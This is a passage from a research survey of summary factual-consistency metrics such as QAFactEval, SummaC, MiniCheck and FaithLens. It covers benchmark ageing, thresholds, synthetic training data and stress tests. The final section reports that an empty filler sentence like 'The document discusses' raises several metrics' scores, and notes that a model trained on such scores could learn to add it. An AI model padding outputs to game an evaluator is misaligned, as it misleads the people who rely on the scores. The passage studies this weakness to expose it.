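| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 69.2 | 62.6 |
| ChatGPT, with reasoning | 66.7 | 60.4 | 49.7 | 50.1 | 60.9 | 56.0 |
| ChatGPT, 0 to 100 | 71.0 | 63.6 | 48.0 | 61.5 | 65.6 | 53.6 |
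| ChatGPT, stars | 71.2 | 65.8 | 55.8 | 53.8 | 70.6 | 57.7 |

On CNN/DailyMail, every metric did worse on the newest systems than on the oldest. QAFactEval fell from 80.3% to 61.6% and SummaC-ZS from 76.3% to 63.3%, while QuestEval lost only 1.5 points. On average, the five trained metrics fell by about 10 points and all nine metrics by about 13.

A pooled score hides most of this, because 70% of the CNN/DailyMail test summaries come from pre-Transformer systems. Weighting each group by its size gives an average of 75.6% for QAFactEval and 64.8% for QuestEval. QAFactEval therefore looks 11 points better, although it is 2 points worse on the summaries that mattered most to developers at the time.

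The age groups also don't all draw on the same datasets, so some of the decline could come from differences between annotators. Two of the larger datasets cover all three groups, which makes it possible to compare the groups within a single dataset. In FRANK, the dataset of Pagnoni and colleagues, all five trained metrics did worse on BART than on the pre-Transformer systems. QAFactEval fell from 77.3% to 54.7%, though DAE lost only half a point. Results in SummEval were mixed, with QAFactEval falling from 81.4% to 65.2% but SummaC-Conv rising from 80.1% to 82.7%.

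Some of the other samples are tiny. The newest CNN/DailyMail group includes 34 summaries from the Polytope dataset, on which SummaC-ZS scored 97.1% and QuestEval 17.6%. All 34 apparently have the same label, since every metric's score on them is a multiple of 1/34. Without them, the average fall for the trained metrics is still about 9.5 points.

The metrics showed no such decline on XSum. Of the eight with scores for both the oldest and the newest systems, six did better on the newest, and the average score across the eight rose by nearly 2 points. The ChatGPT prompts all did best on the early Transformers. One possible reason for the lack of decline is that the metrics had little accuracy to lose on XSum. The four trained metrics with complete results averaged 60% on the oldest XSum summaries and 63% on the newest, while on CNN/DailyMail they fell from 75% to 65%. Differences between annotators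 could also hide a change, because all the older XSum summaries come from one dataset and all the newest from four others. Of AggreFact's two types of summary, only CNN/DailyMail therefore supports the claim that newer systems' errors are harder to detect.

### One threshold for two kinds of summary

For every metric that needed a threshold, the best threshold was on average higher on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum, in all three age groups. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the different styles of the summaries. On CNN/DailyMail even a small departure from the article's wording may be an error, while XSum summaries reword the article so heavily that even correct ones score lower.

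Suppose a metric gives these invented scores to eight summaries from each dataset:

| | Consistent summaries | Inconsistent summaries |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.84 | 0.78, 0.70, 0.62, 0.50 |
| XSum | 0.72, 0.64, 0.55, 0.45 | 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 |

Within each dataset, every consistent summary scores higher than every inconsistent one. A threshold of 0.80 classifies every CNN/DailyMail summary correctly but rejects all the XSum summaries, so balanced accuracy on XSum is 50%. A threshold of 0.40 classifies every XSum summary correctly but passes all the inconsistent CNN/DailyMail summaries. The best compromise is 0.63, which passes two of the four inconsistent CNN/DailyMail summaries and rejects two of the four consistent XSum summaries, for a balanced accuracy of 75% on both datasets.

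A threshold that works well on one dataset can work poorly on another. *MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a later classifier and benchmark, compares a fixed threshold at the midpoint of each metric's range with thresholds tuned for each dataset. On summaries by AggreFact's newest systems, SummaC-Conv scored 65.2% on CNN/DailyMail with the fixed threshold, close to its tuned score of 67.6%. On XSum it scored only 54.5%, compared with 69.7% after tuning. With the fixed threshold, SummaC-ZS did better on XSum (61.5%) than on CNN/DailyMail (51.1%).

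The choice of threshold also affects how the metrics rank. When Tang and colleagues gave each metric a single threshold for the newest systems instead of one per dataset, SummaC-Conv dropped from first place on CNN/DailyMail (70.3%) to last among the trained metrics (61.0%). QuestEval rose from 63.7% to 70.2% and ranked first, although its advantage over the other trained metrics was not statistically significant. QAFactEval rose from 61.6% to 67.8%, so its 18.7-point fall may partly reflect thresholds fitted to very small validation sets.

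### Which errors the metrics find

Tang and colleagues also compared the metrics by type of error. They classified each error as intrinsic or extrinsic, and as affecting a noun phrase or a predicate (roughly, the verb and the words closely tied to it). Writing "rejected" instead of "approved" is an intrinsic predicate error, and adding a manufacturer that is not in the source is an extrinsic noun-phrase error. The table gives each metric's sensitivity, in per cent, on summaries with only one type of error, with CNN/DailyMail before the slash and XSum after it.

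| Error type | SummaC-ZS | QAFactEval | ChatGPT, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic, noun phrase | 66.1 / 50.0 | 56.3 / 66.8 | 56.3 / 83.2 |
| Intrinsic, predicate | 71.7 / 57.5 | 51.7 / 75.2 | 45.0 / 85.8 |
| Extrinsic, noun phrase | 81.8 / 48.6 | 79.1 / 55.1 | 63.2 / 74.2 |
| Extrinsic, predicate | 72.1 / 47.5 | 63.6 / 70.2 | 52.7 / 83.4 |

No metric was best for every error type on both datasets, and the same metric could detect a type of error well on one dataset and poorly on the other. SummaC-ZS, for example, caught 81.8% of the extrinsic noun-phrase errors on CNN/DailyMail but fewer than half on XSum. ChatGPT caught a high share of the errors on XSum, but its balanced accuracy there was only 60% to 69% because it also rejected many correct summaries. About 90% of the summaries analysed came from older systems, so the analysis cannot explain why the metrics did worse on newer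 systems such as BART.

FRANK's classification is more detailed, with seven kinds of error in three groups. The examples refer to the article about the Ebola vaccine approved in 2019, which also reports that scientists sequenced the virus's DNA before running trials.

| Group | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Within one event | Wrong predicate | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine. |
| | Wrong entity | The FDA approved a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. |
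| | Wrong circumstance | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
| Between statements | Wrong or unclear reference | "They" appears, but the summary names nobody it could refer to. |
| | Wrong link | Scientists ran trials and then sequenced the virus's DNA. |
| Unverifiable | Not in the article | China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. |
| | Meaningless grammar | The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started. |

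Pagnoni and colleagues had people label summaries in this way and correlated each metric's scores with the human judgments. A simple correlation would have been misleading. Because XSum summaries contain more errors, a metric that gives them all low scores will agree with people to some extent, even if it does not distinguish good XSum summaries from bad ones. They therefore used partial correlations, which in effect meant subtracting the average for each combination of system and dataset from both the metric's scores and the human scores, then correlating what was left.

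The correlations were low. FactCC reached 0.36 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.07 on XSum, and DAE reached 0.25 and 0.04. Pagnoni and colleagues then left out one group of errors at a time and measured how the correlations changed, to see which errors mattered. FactCC was the best metric for errors within one event but almost useless for errors between statements. Leaving out the errors between statements raised the correlations of two question-answering metrics. DAE handled these errors best, although *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* later used the same labels and found DAE weak on links between sentences.

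These results suggest that the metrics declined on CNN/DailyMail partly because BART made relatively more of the errors that FactCC and the question-answering metrics missed. Wrong entities appeared in 46% of an early sequence-to-sequence model's flawed summaries and 25% of BART's, while the share with reference errors rose from 15% to 33%. Annotators also missed reference errors. When two annotators marked one and the third disagreed, the third saw no error at all in 70% of cases. A system's age doesn't fully explain the pattern, though, because the older pointer-generator network had an even higher share of reference errors, at 39%.

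Pagnoni and colleagues also compared pretrained with non-pretrained systems. They wrote that FactCC, DAE and one of the question-answering metrics did significantly better on the non-pretrained ones, and concluded that artificial training errors most resemble the mistakes those systems make. But they wrote the opposite about FactCC and DAE in the accompanying figure's caption, so this result is weak support for AggreFact.

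Both studies found that a metric's strengths depend on the dataset, but their error categories do not match well. Tang and colleagues left out errors in how sentences connect and counted reference errors, along with wrong dates and places, as intrinsic noun-phrase errors. The labels are also uncertain. Even when all three of FRANK's annotators agreed that a sentence contained an error, their agreement on its type was only 0.39.

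### Benchmarks age with the systems they test

BART, PEGASUS and T5 date from around 2019 and 2020, and general language models have since replaced them for most summarisation, so even AggreFact's "newest" results are now out of date. Its broader argument still applies. A benchmark made of errors from one generation of systems measures how well a metric finds those errors, and progress on it may not help with the next generation of systems. Tang and colleagues recommended "living" benchmarks that researchers would keep updating with outputs from stronger systems.

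Several later benchmarks use the output of language models. *MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact, which keeps only AggreFact's newest group and adds eight other datasets. One of these, TofuEval, contains language models' summaries of interviews and council meetings, and others contain answers from chatbots and search engines that annotators checked against documents. RAGTruth covers answers by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models, and FaithBench (2025) covers summaries by more recent models.

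Newer outputs are not always harder to judge. *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains* (2024) reports that QuestEval had an AUC of 0.71 on CNN/DailyMail summaries from AggreFact's newest group and 0.87 on CNN/DailyMail summaries by language models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4. Even ROUGE-L, which only measures overlapping words, rose from 0.69 to 0.85 between the same two sets. The age of a system alone does not predict how well metrics judge its outputs, so a new benchmark has to measure their performance on current outputs.

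Old test sets are still in use. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of how consistently LLM judges repeat their own verdicts, uses the six datasets that Laban and colleagues pooled. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a language model, includes 400 summaries from a 2019 dataset and 1,250 from a 2020 one among its tests. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, say that many language models have probably been trained on CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and call for regularly refreshed private test sets.

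Keeping benchmarks current is difficult because human labelling takes time. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, argue that a benchmark's relevance depends on the models whose outputs it contains, and so changes as new models appear. Their benchmark, TRIVIA+, appeared in May 2026 with answers from Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and an unnamed commercial model released in 2024.

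## MiniCheck: training on errors written by language models

FactCC's rules cannot reproduce most of the mistakes that summarisers make, so researchers used language models to create more realistic training data. Some had language models insert errors into correct summaries, and others had them label existing model-written summaries. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett kept the claim unchanged and used GPT-4 to remove the information supporting it from the source.

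### From inserted errors to real summaries

In *FALSESUM*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) trained a generator to put plausible errors into human-written CNN/DailyMail summaries. A program lists who did what in the article and masks some words in a summary sentence. In training, the generator learns to restore the original sentence. To get an error, the researchers delete the correct words from the list, so the generator has to fill the gap with something else. A control word determines whether it uses other material from the article, which gives an intrinsic error, or invents something, which gives an extrinsic one. For example, the generator turned "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" into "Many of the children face federal fraud charges", changing the subject and the verb together, which none of FactCC's rules can do.

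On four benchmarks, NLI models trained with Falsesum data did better than those trained with earlier datasets of document-length examples, including FactCC's. But Falsesum still inserts errors into summaries that people wrote.

In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) used mistakes made by real summarisation models. They trained five sizes of the T5 model on XSum, had them summarise CNN/DailyMail articles, and prompted FLAN-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model, to label each summary as consistent or inconsistent. This produced 1.4 million examples, about a third of them labelled inconsistent. FLAN-PaLM labelled 68% of the smallest model's summaries and 14% of the largest's as inconsistent, so the data include errors from both weak and fairly strong systems.

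The researchers then compared the methods on equal terms. They took 100,000 examples from each, all based on CNN/DailyMail articles, and added them to ANLI, an NLI dataset whose human authors tried to fool existing models. The table gives the AUC of an 11-billion-parameter T5 classifier after each kind of training:

| Training data | CNN/DailyMail summaries | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI only | 0.811 | 0.850 |
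| ANLI and FactCC | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| ANLI and Falsesum | 0.878 | 0.754 |
| ANLI and TrueTeacher | 0.879 | 0.860 |

Falsesum improved results on familiar articles as much as TrueTeacher did, but worsened results on XSum more than FactCC's rules did. Only TrueTeacher improved results on both. The comparison somewhat favours TrueTeacher because its summarisers were trained on XSum, so the classifier had seen summaries in that style even though the articles were new.

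### How MiniCheck's training data work

Tang, Laban and Durrett started from two weaknesses of existing classifiers, which handle poorly sentences that contain several facts and facts whose evidence is spread over several sentences. In one of their examples, a summary of an interview says that airlines blame weather and labour problems, "but experts disagree". The expert had disagreed only about labour, so a classifier has to check four separate facts to find the unsupported one.

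Their claim-to-document procedure starts from about 400 claims taken from Wikipedia:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts, each a single statement.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a short news article containing all these sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes further documents, each without one of the sentences. The researchers keep a document if a GPT-4 check finds that the missing fact no longer follows from the other sentence in its pair and the claim's other facts.
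5. GPT-3.5 merges every possible subset of the facts into a claim of its own, and a program pairs these claims with all the documents. Three facts give seven claims.

One of the claims is that over 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000. The document doesn't mention the number 3,000. One sentence gives the stadium's old capacity as 1,500 and another says that a renovation doubled it, so a reader has to combine them. Removing a sentence changes the labels as follows:

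| Document | Over 5,000 were staying there | The stadium holds 3,000 | Full claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Without the doubling | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Without the old capacity | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Without the size of the caravan | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |

The full claim is the same in every row, so a classifier cannot learn the label from the claim alone. Matching words doesn't help much either, since the documents all describe a camp at the stadium. The classifier has to check both facts and combine the two sentences about capacity to get the labels right.

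The document-to-claim procedure applies the same idea to about 300 real news articles. The researchers divided each article into three parts and had GPT-4 summarise each part in one sentence. They then deleted the source sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 judged which facts in the summary still had support. They also paired each summary sentence with the other two parts of its article. Those parts may support the same fact, so the classifier has to recognise support even when the wording differs.

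Each procedure produced about 7,000 examples, and the researchers trained three models on them. The best, a 770-million-parameter version of Flan-T5, was also trained on 21,000 ANLI examples. Training on the real news articles last worked better than mixing all the data together. The researchers suspect this order kept the classifier from adapting too closely to GPT-4's prose.

Because the procedures remove evidence, most of their errors are extrinsic. The contradictions come mainly from ANLI. The researchers also asked GPT-4 to produce errors directly, either by inserting a mistake into a correct summary or by writing an unsupporting document in one step. Classifiers trained on these simpler data did poorly on new examples from the full procedures, and one did worse than chance. Those test examples were synthetic, so the result does not show how classifiers trained on the simpler data would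 perform on real outputs.

### Results on LLM-AggreFact

Tang, Laban and Durrett built LLM-AggreFact to test classifiers on errors that nobody had introduced deliberately. They left out two well-known benchmarks because language models had been instructed to write the errors in them. The original version has about 13,000 test claims in total, drawn from ten datasets. A claim with only partial support counts as unsupported. The overall score is the unweighted average of the balanced accuracies on the ten datasets, so a dataset of 358 claims counts as much as one of 3,702. The classifiers use one fixed threshold throughout.

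The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent. AlignScore was the best earlier classifier, and GPT-4 is the version from January 2024.

| Dataset and material | Share unsupported | AlignScore | GPT-4 | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact: CNN/DailyMail summaries | 10% | 52.4 | 66.7 | 69.9 |
| AggreFact: XSum summaries | 49% | 71.4 | 76.5 | 74.3 |
| TofuEval: interview summaries | 24% | 69.2 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
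| TofuEval: council meeting summaries | 19% | 72.6 | 79.9 | 77.3 |
| WiCE: Wikipedia sentences and their citations | 69% | 66.0 | 80.4 | 72.2 |
| REVEAL: steps in a model's reasoning | 77% | 85.3 | 87.8 | 86.2 |
| ClaimVerify: answers from search engines | 27% | 69.6 | 67.6 | 74.6 |
| FactCheck-GPT: single facts from model answers | 76% | 74.3 | 79.9 | 74.7 |
| ExpertQA: answers to experts' questions | 20% | 58.3 | 59.2 | 59.0 |
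| LFQA: long answers to questions | 41% | 84.5 | 83.1 | 85.2 |
| Average | | 70.4 | 75.3 | 74.7 |

MiniCheck's average accuracy was within 0.6 points of GPT-4's, although the two differed by up to 8 points on individual datasets. Checking the whole test set cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4, more than 400 times as much. That gap narrows if GPT-4 checks a whole summary at once instead of one sentence at a time. On TofuEval, this cut GPT-4's cost from $16.70 to $6.72 with about the same accuracy. AlignScore, an earlier small classifier, cost only $0.20, so MiniCheck's advance was its higher accuracy at a similar cost.

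Removing the claim-to-document examples from the training data lowered the average to 72.7%, and removing the document-to-claim examples lowered it to 71.5%. Removing both, which left only ANLI, lowered it to 59.9%. Much of that last drop came from using a single threshold for all datasets. With a threshold tuned for each dataset, the ANLI-only version reached 69.1%, against 75.1% for the full MiniCheck. The synthetic data therefore improved the classifier's ability to separate supported claims from unsupported ones by about 6 points, and also let one threshold work on almost every dataset.

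The same 14,000 synthetic examples raised AlignScore from 70.4% to 72.7%, although it had already learned from 4.7 million examples.

Splitting each claim into atomic facts before checking it made little difference. GPT-4 gained 0.3 points and MiniCheck lost 1.4, while splitting required two to four times as many checks. The small effect is surprising because an output counts as inconsistent if even one of its facts is unsupported. On CNN/DailyMail, where a "claim" is a whole summary of several sentences, splitting raised GPT-4's score from 66.7% to 70.1% but lowered MiniCheck's from 69.9% to 65.9%.

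### Later classifiers and the current leaders

LLM-AggreFact's maintainers later added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, and opened a public ranking, which they describe in *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. The top model at the time was a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck from the company Bespoke Labs. It was trained on synthetic data generated by Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, instead of GPT-4. The maintainers attribute its performance to the company's proprietary data selection method.

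*FactCG* (2025) describes a classifier trained on claims that depend on several linked facts. Its developers generated these claims using a graph of how the facts in a text connect. When they removed all the graph-based data from one version's training set, its average score on LLM-AggreFact fell by only 1.9 points, but its score on CNN/DailyMail fell by 8.1.

The next step was to train classifiers to explain their verdicts. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from FactCG's training examples and had the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 write reasoning and an explanation for each. They discarded an example if DeepSeek's verdict differed from the existing label, if the explanation did not make the correct label more likely, or if the example did not help with a varied set of other cases. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the remaining examples, then improved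 it through reinforcement learning, with one reward for a correct verdict and another for an explanation that led an untrained copy of the same Llama model to the correct verdict.

FaithLens reached an average macro F1 of 86.4%, about the same as GPT-5.2 (86.1%) and well above the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck (80.7%) and FactCG (78.2%). Without filtering, it scored 81.2%. Running it on 1,200 examples cost $0.10, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2. These F1 scores come from a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact and one further dataset, so they are not comparable with the balanced accuracies on the leaderboard.

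Two 2026 papers continue the work on small classifiers that explain their verdicts. *ThinknCheck* also uses a language model to write step-by-step reasoning for training, and *InFi-Check* introduces a classifier that names the type of error, using FRANK's categories.

According to *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), the best single model on the leaderboard in mid-November 2026 was nimble-v4-max, a 27-billion-parameter model from Bespoke Labs, with an average balanced accuracy of 79.5%. The GauntletScore system, which combines three commercial models and is sold by Hobbs and Hinson's company, also scored 79.5%. Its 95% confidence interval, 78.5% to 80.5%, includes the three highest published averages, so their order means little. A general frontier model, prompted once per claim, did about as well as GauntletScore on a sample of 2,992 claims.

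Progress since MiniCheck has been uneven. On the ten original datasets, nimble-v4-max averages 78.4%, 3.7 points more than the 2024 MiniCheck. About two-fifths of that gain comes from WiCE, where the score rose from 72.2% to 87.1%. On CNN/DailyMail, nimble-v4-max scores 67.6%, below both MiniCheck at 69.9% and FactCG, a 435-million-parameter model, at 70.1%. All the leading systems still score close to 60% on ExpertQA.

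The averages also don't show how many errors the classifiers miss. Hobbs and Hinson measured the sensitivity of two of their commercial models, and each caught only about two-thirds of unsupported claims on average across the eleven datasets. On CNN/DailyMail, the better of the two caught 21 of 57 inconsistent summaries. GauntletScore caught 33, partly because it checks a summary sentence by sentence and so can isolate a single wrong detail. But it also rejected more supported claims, 18% on average, compared with 11% to 12% for the two commercial models.

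### A few thousand human labels instead

Luo, Fan and colleagues, in *On the Intractability to Synthesize Factual Inconsistencies in Summarization*, doubt that better synthetic errors will solve the problem. They found that many of the errors leading classifiers had missed came from wrongly combining parts of the source. One article said that people were catching goldfish of up to 2 kg and koi carp of up to 8 kg, and the summary gave the goldfish the carp's weight. The researchers argue that developers could keep adding ways to produce such errors, including with language models, but would always be responding to failures already found.

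They trained a classifier called FactFT on 2,857 real summaries with human labels. To avoid overfitting, they took a 0.9-billion-parameter NLI model and adjusted only a small set of added weights, equal to 0.14% of its size. They also trained the same model on FactCC's rule-made examples, which allows a direct comparison. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent on the six datasets that Laban and colleagues pooled:

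| Test set | Human labels | FactCC's rules |
|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 82.3 | 78.0 |
| FactCC | 91.0 | 89.3 |
| FRANK | 87.1 | 78.2 |
| SummEval | 85.7 | 74.2 |
| Polytope | 51.0 | 60.9 |
| XSumFaith | 57.7 | 66.0 |
| Average | 75.8 | 74.4 |

Training on a few thousand human labels gave better results than training on far more rule-generated examples on four datasets, by up to 11.5 points, but much worse results on the other two. Only 129 of the human-labelled examples came from XSum, and nearly all were inconsistent, which may explain why FactFT rejected too many XSum summaries. Goyal and Durrett had earlier seen the same problem in reverse, when a classifier trained on XSum labels did poorly on CNN/DailyMail.

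FactFT did not depend entirely on training on each dataset's labels. When the researchers left out one dataset at a time from training and tested on it, the average rose slightly, to 76.7%. But they apparently still used labelled examples from the omitted dataset to choose the best version of the classifier, so the test material was not wholly unfamiliar.

This is good evidence against generating errors with rules, but it tells us little about MiniCheck, because Luo and colleagues did not include errors made with language models in their comparison. FactFT's 75.8% and MiniCheck's 74.7% come from different benchmarks, so they cannot be compared directly. The two approaches also overlap, since MiniCheck was trained partly on 21,000 human-labelled ANLI examples and FactFT started from a model trained on human-labelled NLI data.

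TrueTeacher's results suggest that the realism of the errors may matter more than the source of the labels. Its labels come from a language model, but its errors are real, and it was the only synthetic method in its comparison that performed well on both kinds of article. The evidence directly supports FactFT's approach for a developer who checks one kind of text and can label a few thousand outputs. MiniCheck has been tested on a much wider range of texts without new labels or thresholds for each.

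### Does the classifier inherit its teacher's blind spots?

A classifier that learns from GPT-4's judgments might also learn GPT-4's mistakes. In TrueTeacher, the classifier can copy its teacher model's mistakes directly, because the teacher assigns every label. Tang, Laban and Durrett tried to limit this risk by asking GPT-4 easier questions. They expected many wrong labels if they asked it whether a whole document supports a whole claim, so they had it compare short passages with single facts instead.

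GPT-4's judgment still affects MiniCheck's training data. In the claim-to-document procedure, GPT-4 labeled 53% of the documents with a sentence removed as still supporting the claim, and the researchers discarded these. If GPT-4 mislabeled some of them, MiniCheck was not trained on the errors that GPT-4 misses. In the other procedure, the researchers assumed that GPT-4's one-sentence summaries were correct, so any unsupported detail in a summary would have entered the training data as part of a consistent claim. FaithLens's filter could have a similar effect, since it removes every case in which DeepSeek disagrees with the existing label. These problems follow from how the procedures work, but none of the studies measured how often they occur.

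To measure the accuracy of the automatic labels, three of the MiniCheck researchers labelled 40 examples from each procedure themselves and settled their disagreements by discussion. The automatic labels were right in 80% of the claim-to-document examples and 78% of the others, while the individual annotators averaged 85% and 88%. Many of the disputed cases were matters of interpretation. For example, one claim placed a couple's wedding in the village of Spean Bridge, while the document mentioned only that they lived there afterwards. The samples are small, and the rate of wrong labels does not show whether the classifier repeated the mistakes.

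A student model can outperform its teacher even when the teacher's labels are imperfect. With the full TrueTeacher data, the T5 classifier had an average AUC of 0.878, compared with 0.849 for its teacher, FLAN-PaLM, and it scored higher on all five test datasets. FaithLens scored 86.4%, compared with 84.4% for its teacher, DeepSeek. Gekhman and colleagues found that filtering out doubtful labels made the remaining labels more accurate but did not improve the student. Both students had also trained on human-labelled examples, which could have corrected some of their teachers' errors.

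Average scores cannot settle the question, however, because two classifiers with the same sensitivity may miss the same errors or different ones. Suppose a teacher and a student each miss 30 of 100 inconsistent outputs:

| | Unrelated mistakes | Largely shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss the error | 9 | 25 |
| Only the student misses it | 21 | 5 |
| Only the teacher misses it | 21 | 5 |
| Both catch it | 49 | 65 |

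Each has a sensitivity of 70% in both columns. Used together, they catch 91 errors if their mistakes are unrelated, but only 75 if they mostly miss the same errors. Some overlap is expected anyway, because some errors are hard for every classifier. A proper test would check whether the student shares more mistakes with its teacher than an equally accurate classifier with a different teacher does. The MiniCheck, TrueTeacher and FaithLens studies do not report this comparison.

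MiniCheck and GPT-4 differ by 7 to 8 points on ClaimVerify and WiCE, with each model ahead on one of the two datasets, so MiniCheck is clearly not a copy of its teacher. Hobbs and Hinson also cite a 2026 study by Do Rosario and Atef in which a small checking model and a frontier model were equally accurate on 495 LLM-AggreFact claims but made different errors. Neither result isolates the effect of using GPT-4 as the teacher. Until someone measures that effect, a developer who uses GPT-4 to double-check MiniCheck cannot know how independent the two models' verdicts are.

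## Edited summaries as a test of what the scores respond to

A metric can agree with human labels without measuring consistency. Consistent summaries often copy more of the source than inconsistent ones do, so a metric that measured only copying would still match many of the labels. Researchers can separate consistency from copying by editing a summary and scoring it again. The score should rise if the edit corrects an error and stay the same if it changes only the wording.

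Take the earlier summary that dates the FDA's approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2014 instead of 2019:

| Edit | Edited summary | The score should |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the error | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. | Rise |
| Reword | The first Ebola vaccine won FDA approval in 2014. | Stay the same |
| Add filler | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014. The document discusses. | Stay the same |

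In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024, revised 2025) tested six metrics with edits like these. They use "factuality" to mean consistency with the source. The metrics are QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval (a T5 model that answers yes-or-no questions about a text) and an LLM judge (GPT-4o-mini prompted to give a consistency score).

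### Easy and hard examples

Before editing any summaries, Ramprasad and Wallace measured how well surface features alone predict human labels. They trained a small neural network on six features, including the word pairs a summary shares with its source, the proportion of its names that also appear in the source, and how much shorter it is than the source. A summary can do well on all of these features even if it reverses who sued whom.

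They then used the network to sort other examples. The fifth with the least confident predictions counted as medium. The rest were easy if the network predicted their labels correctly and hard if it did not. All six metrics had their highest AUC on the easy examples. The AUC of QuestEval and SummaC-Conv fell sharply on the medium and hard examples. The three trained classifiers and the judge fell less on the medium examples but still did poorly on the hard ones.

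This pattern fits the idea that the metrics rely on surface cues. But hard examples are those whose human labels contradict these cues, and a wrong label creates the same contradiction. Some hard examples may therefore be mislabelled, which would lower the AUC of a metric that judged them correctly. Edited summaries give cleaner evidence because most of the text stays the same.

### Corrections and harmless rewrites

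Ramprasad and Wallace took the corrections from GenAudit, a dataset in which annotators had fixed errors in language models' summaries with as few changes as possible. They made the harmless rewrites by having a GPT-4 model change summaries in eight ways, such as paraphrasing, reordering sentences, replacing words with synonyms and adding an irrelevant sentence from the source.

QuestEval's scores did not rise meaningfully after corrections. Adding a source sentence to an inconsistent summary raised the other trained metrics' scores disproportionately, often by as much as a real correction did. Harmless negation also strongly affected MiniCheck and UniEval scores. For example, one summary said that a writer mistakenly believed a test was on a certain day, and scores often fell when the rewrite said that the writer did not realise the test was on another day. Only the LLM judge consistently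 distinguished corrections from rewrites, although negation slightly affected its scores too.

Adding sentences copied from the source raises a summary's score partly because the score is an average over sentences. The three-sentence summary from *SummaC* had a mean of 0.67 despite its unsupported last sentence. If a fourth sentence copied from the source scored 0.99, the mean would rise to 0.75.

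In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) applied seven of these kinds of rewrite to summaries of science-fiction stories, court judgments and computer-science papers. The sources average between 6,000 and 15,000 tokens, more than most metrics can process at once, so the researchers scored each summary sentence against the most similar passages in the source. They kept the highest score for each sentence and averaged those scores across the summary. They tested six metrics, none of them an LLM judge. MiniCheck and UniEval were the steadiest, but both again did badly on harmless negation. AlignScore and SummaC-ZS were the least reliable.

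MiniCheck's steadiness is less impressive than it looks because some of its scores had little room to fall. With the longest passages, it averaged only 0.19 for the original, expert-written summaries of the stories and 0.15 for the original summaries of the papers. On the court judgments, where it averaged 0.60, negation lowered its scores the most. Scores also depended on the length of the passages. Adding two sentences of context on either side raised AlignScore's average on the court judgments from 0.36 to 0.64, although neither the summaries nor the judgments had changed.

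Both studies assume that the rewrites were harmless. Ramprasad and Wallace spot-checked theirs. Mujahid and colleagues did no human check and used an NLI model to compare each rewrite with the original summary. The model found few contradictions except in the negated versions, where it could not distinguish a harmless negation from a real change of meaning. Some of the drops in score after negation may therefore have been correct.

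### Raising a score with filler

Ramprasad and Wallace next looked for text that raises scores without adding facts. For each metric, they listed the word pairs that were unusually common in the top-scoring fifth of summaries. These included "the document" and "document discusses", so they tried the fragment "The document discusses" as filler. They also tried a full sentence, which for some metrics read "The summary entails the information the document discusses."

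SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scored these phrases on their own over 0.2 points higher than the real summaries. Appending them to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as a real correction did. This was often a larger gain than switching from BART or a 7-billion-parameter model to GPT-4 or Gemini produced. A developer could therefore move a weak model up a ranking by adding one empty sentence to each of its outputs, and a model trained to raise the score might learn to add such sentences itself. The LLM judge's scores barely changed.

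The table gives four examples, which Ramprasad and Wallace selected to illustrate the effect:

| Metric | Subject of the claim | Claim alone | Filler alone | Claim with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 147 people in critical condition | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | Confidentiality benefits of a text-encoding method | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | UK release date of the PlayStation 4 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
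| MiniCheck | "Structural memory" in water | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

At a threshold of 0.5, all four claims fail on their own, but three pass when the filler is added. The claim about 147 people is the false summary that Cao and colleagues' corrector failed to repair.

For UniEval and MiniCheck, the last score is almost exactly the mean of the two before it, as it would be if the metric scored each sentence separately and averaged the results. Averaging would also produce gains of the usual size, since adding a sentence that scores 0.98 to a three-sentence summary with a mean of 0.5 raises the mean by 0.12. Using the lowest sentence score instead would leave the claim about water at 0.005. For SummaC-Conv and AlignScore, however, the combined score is well above the mean, so averaging cannot be the whole explanation.

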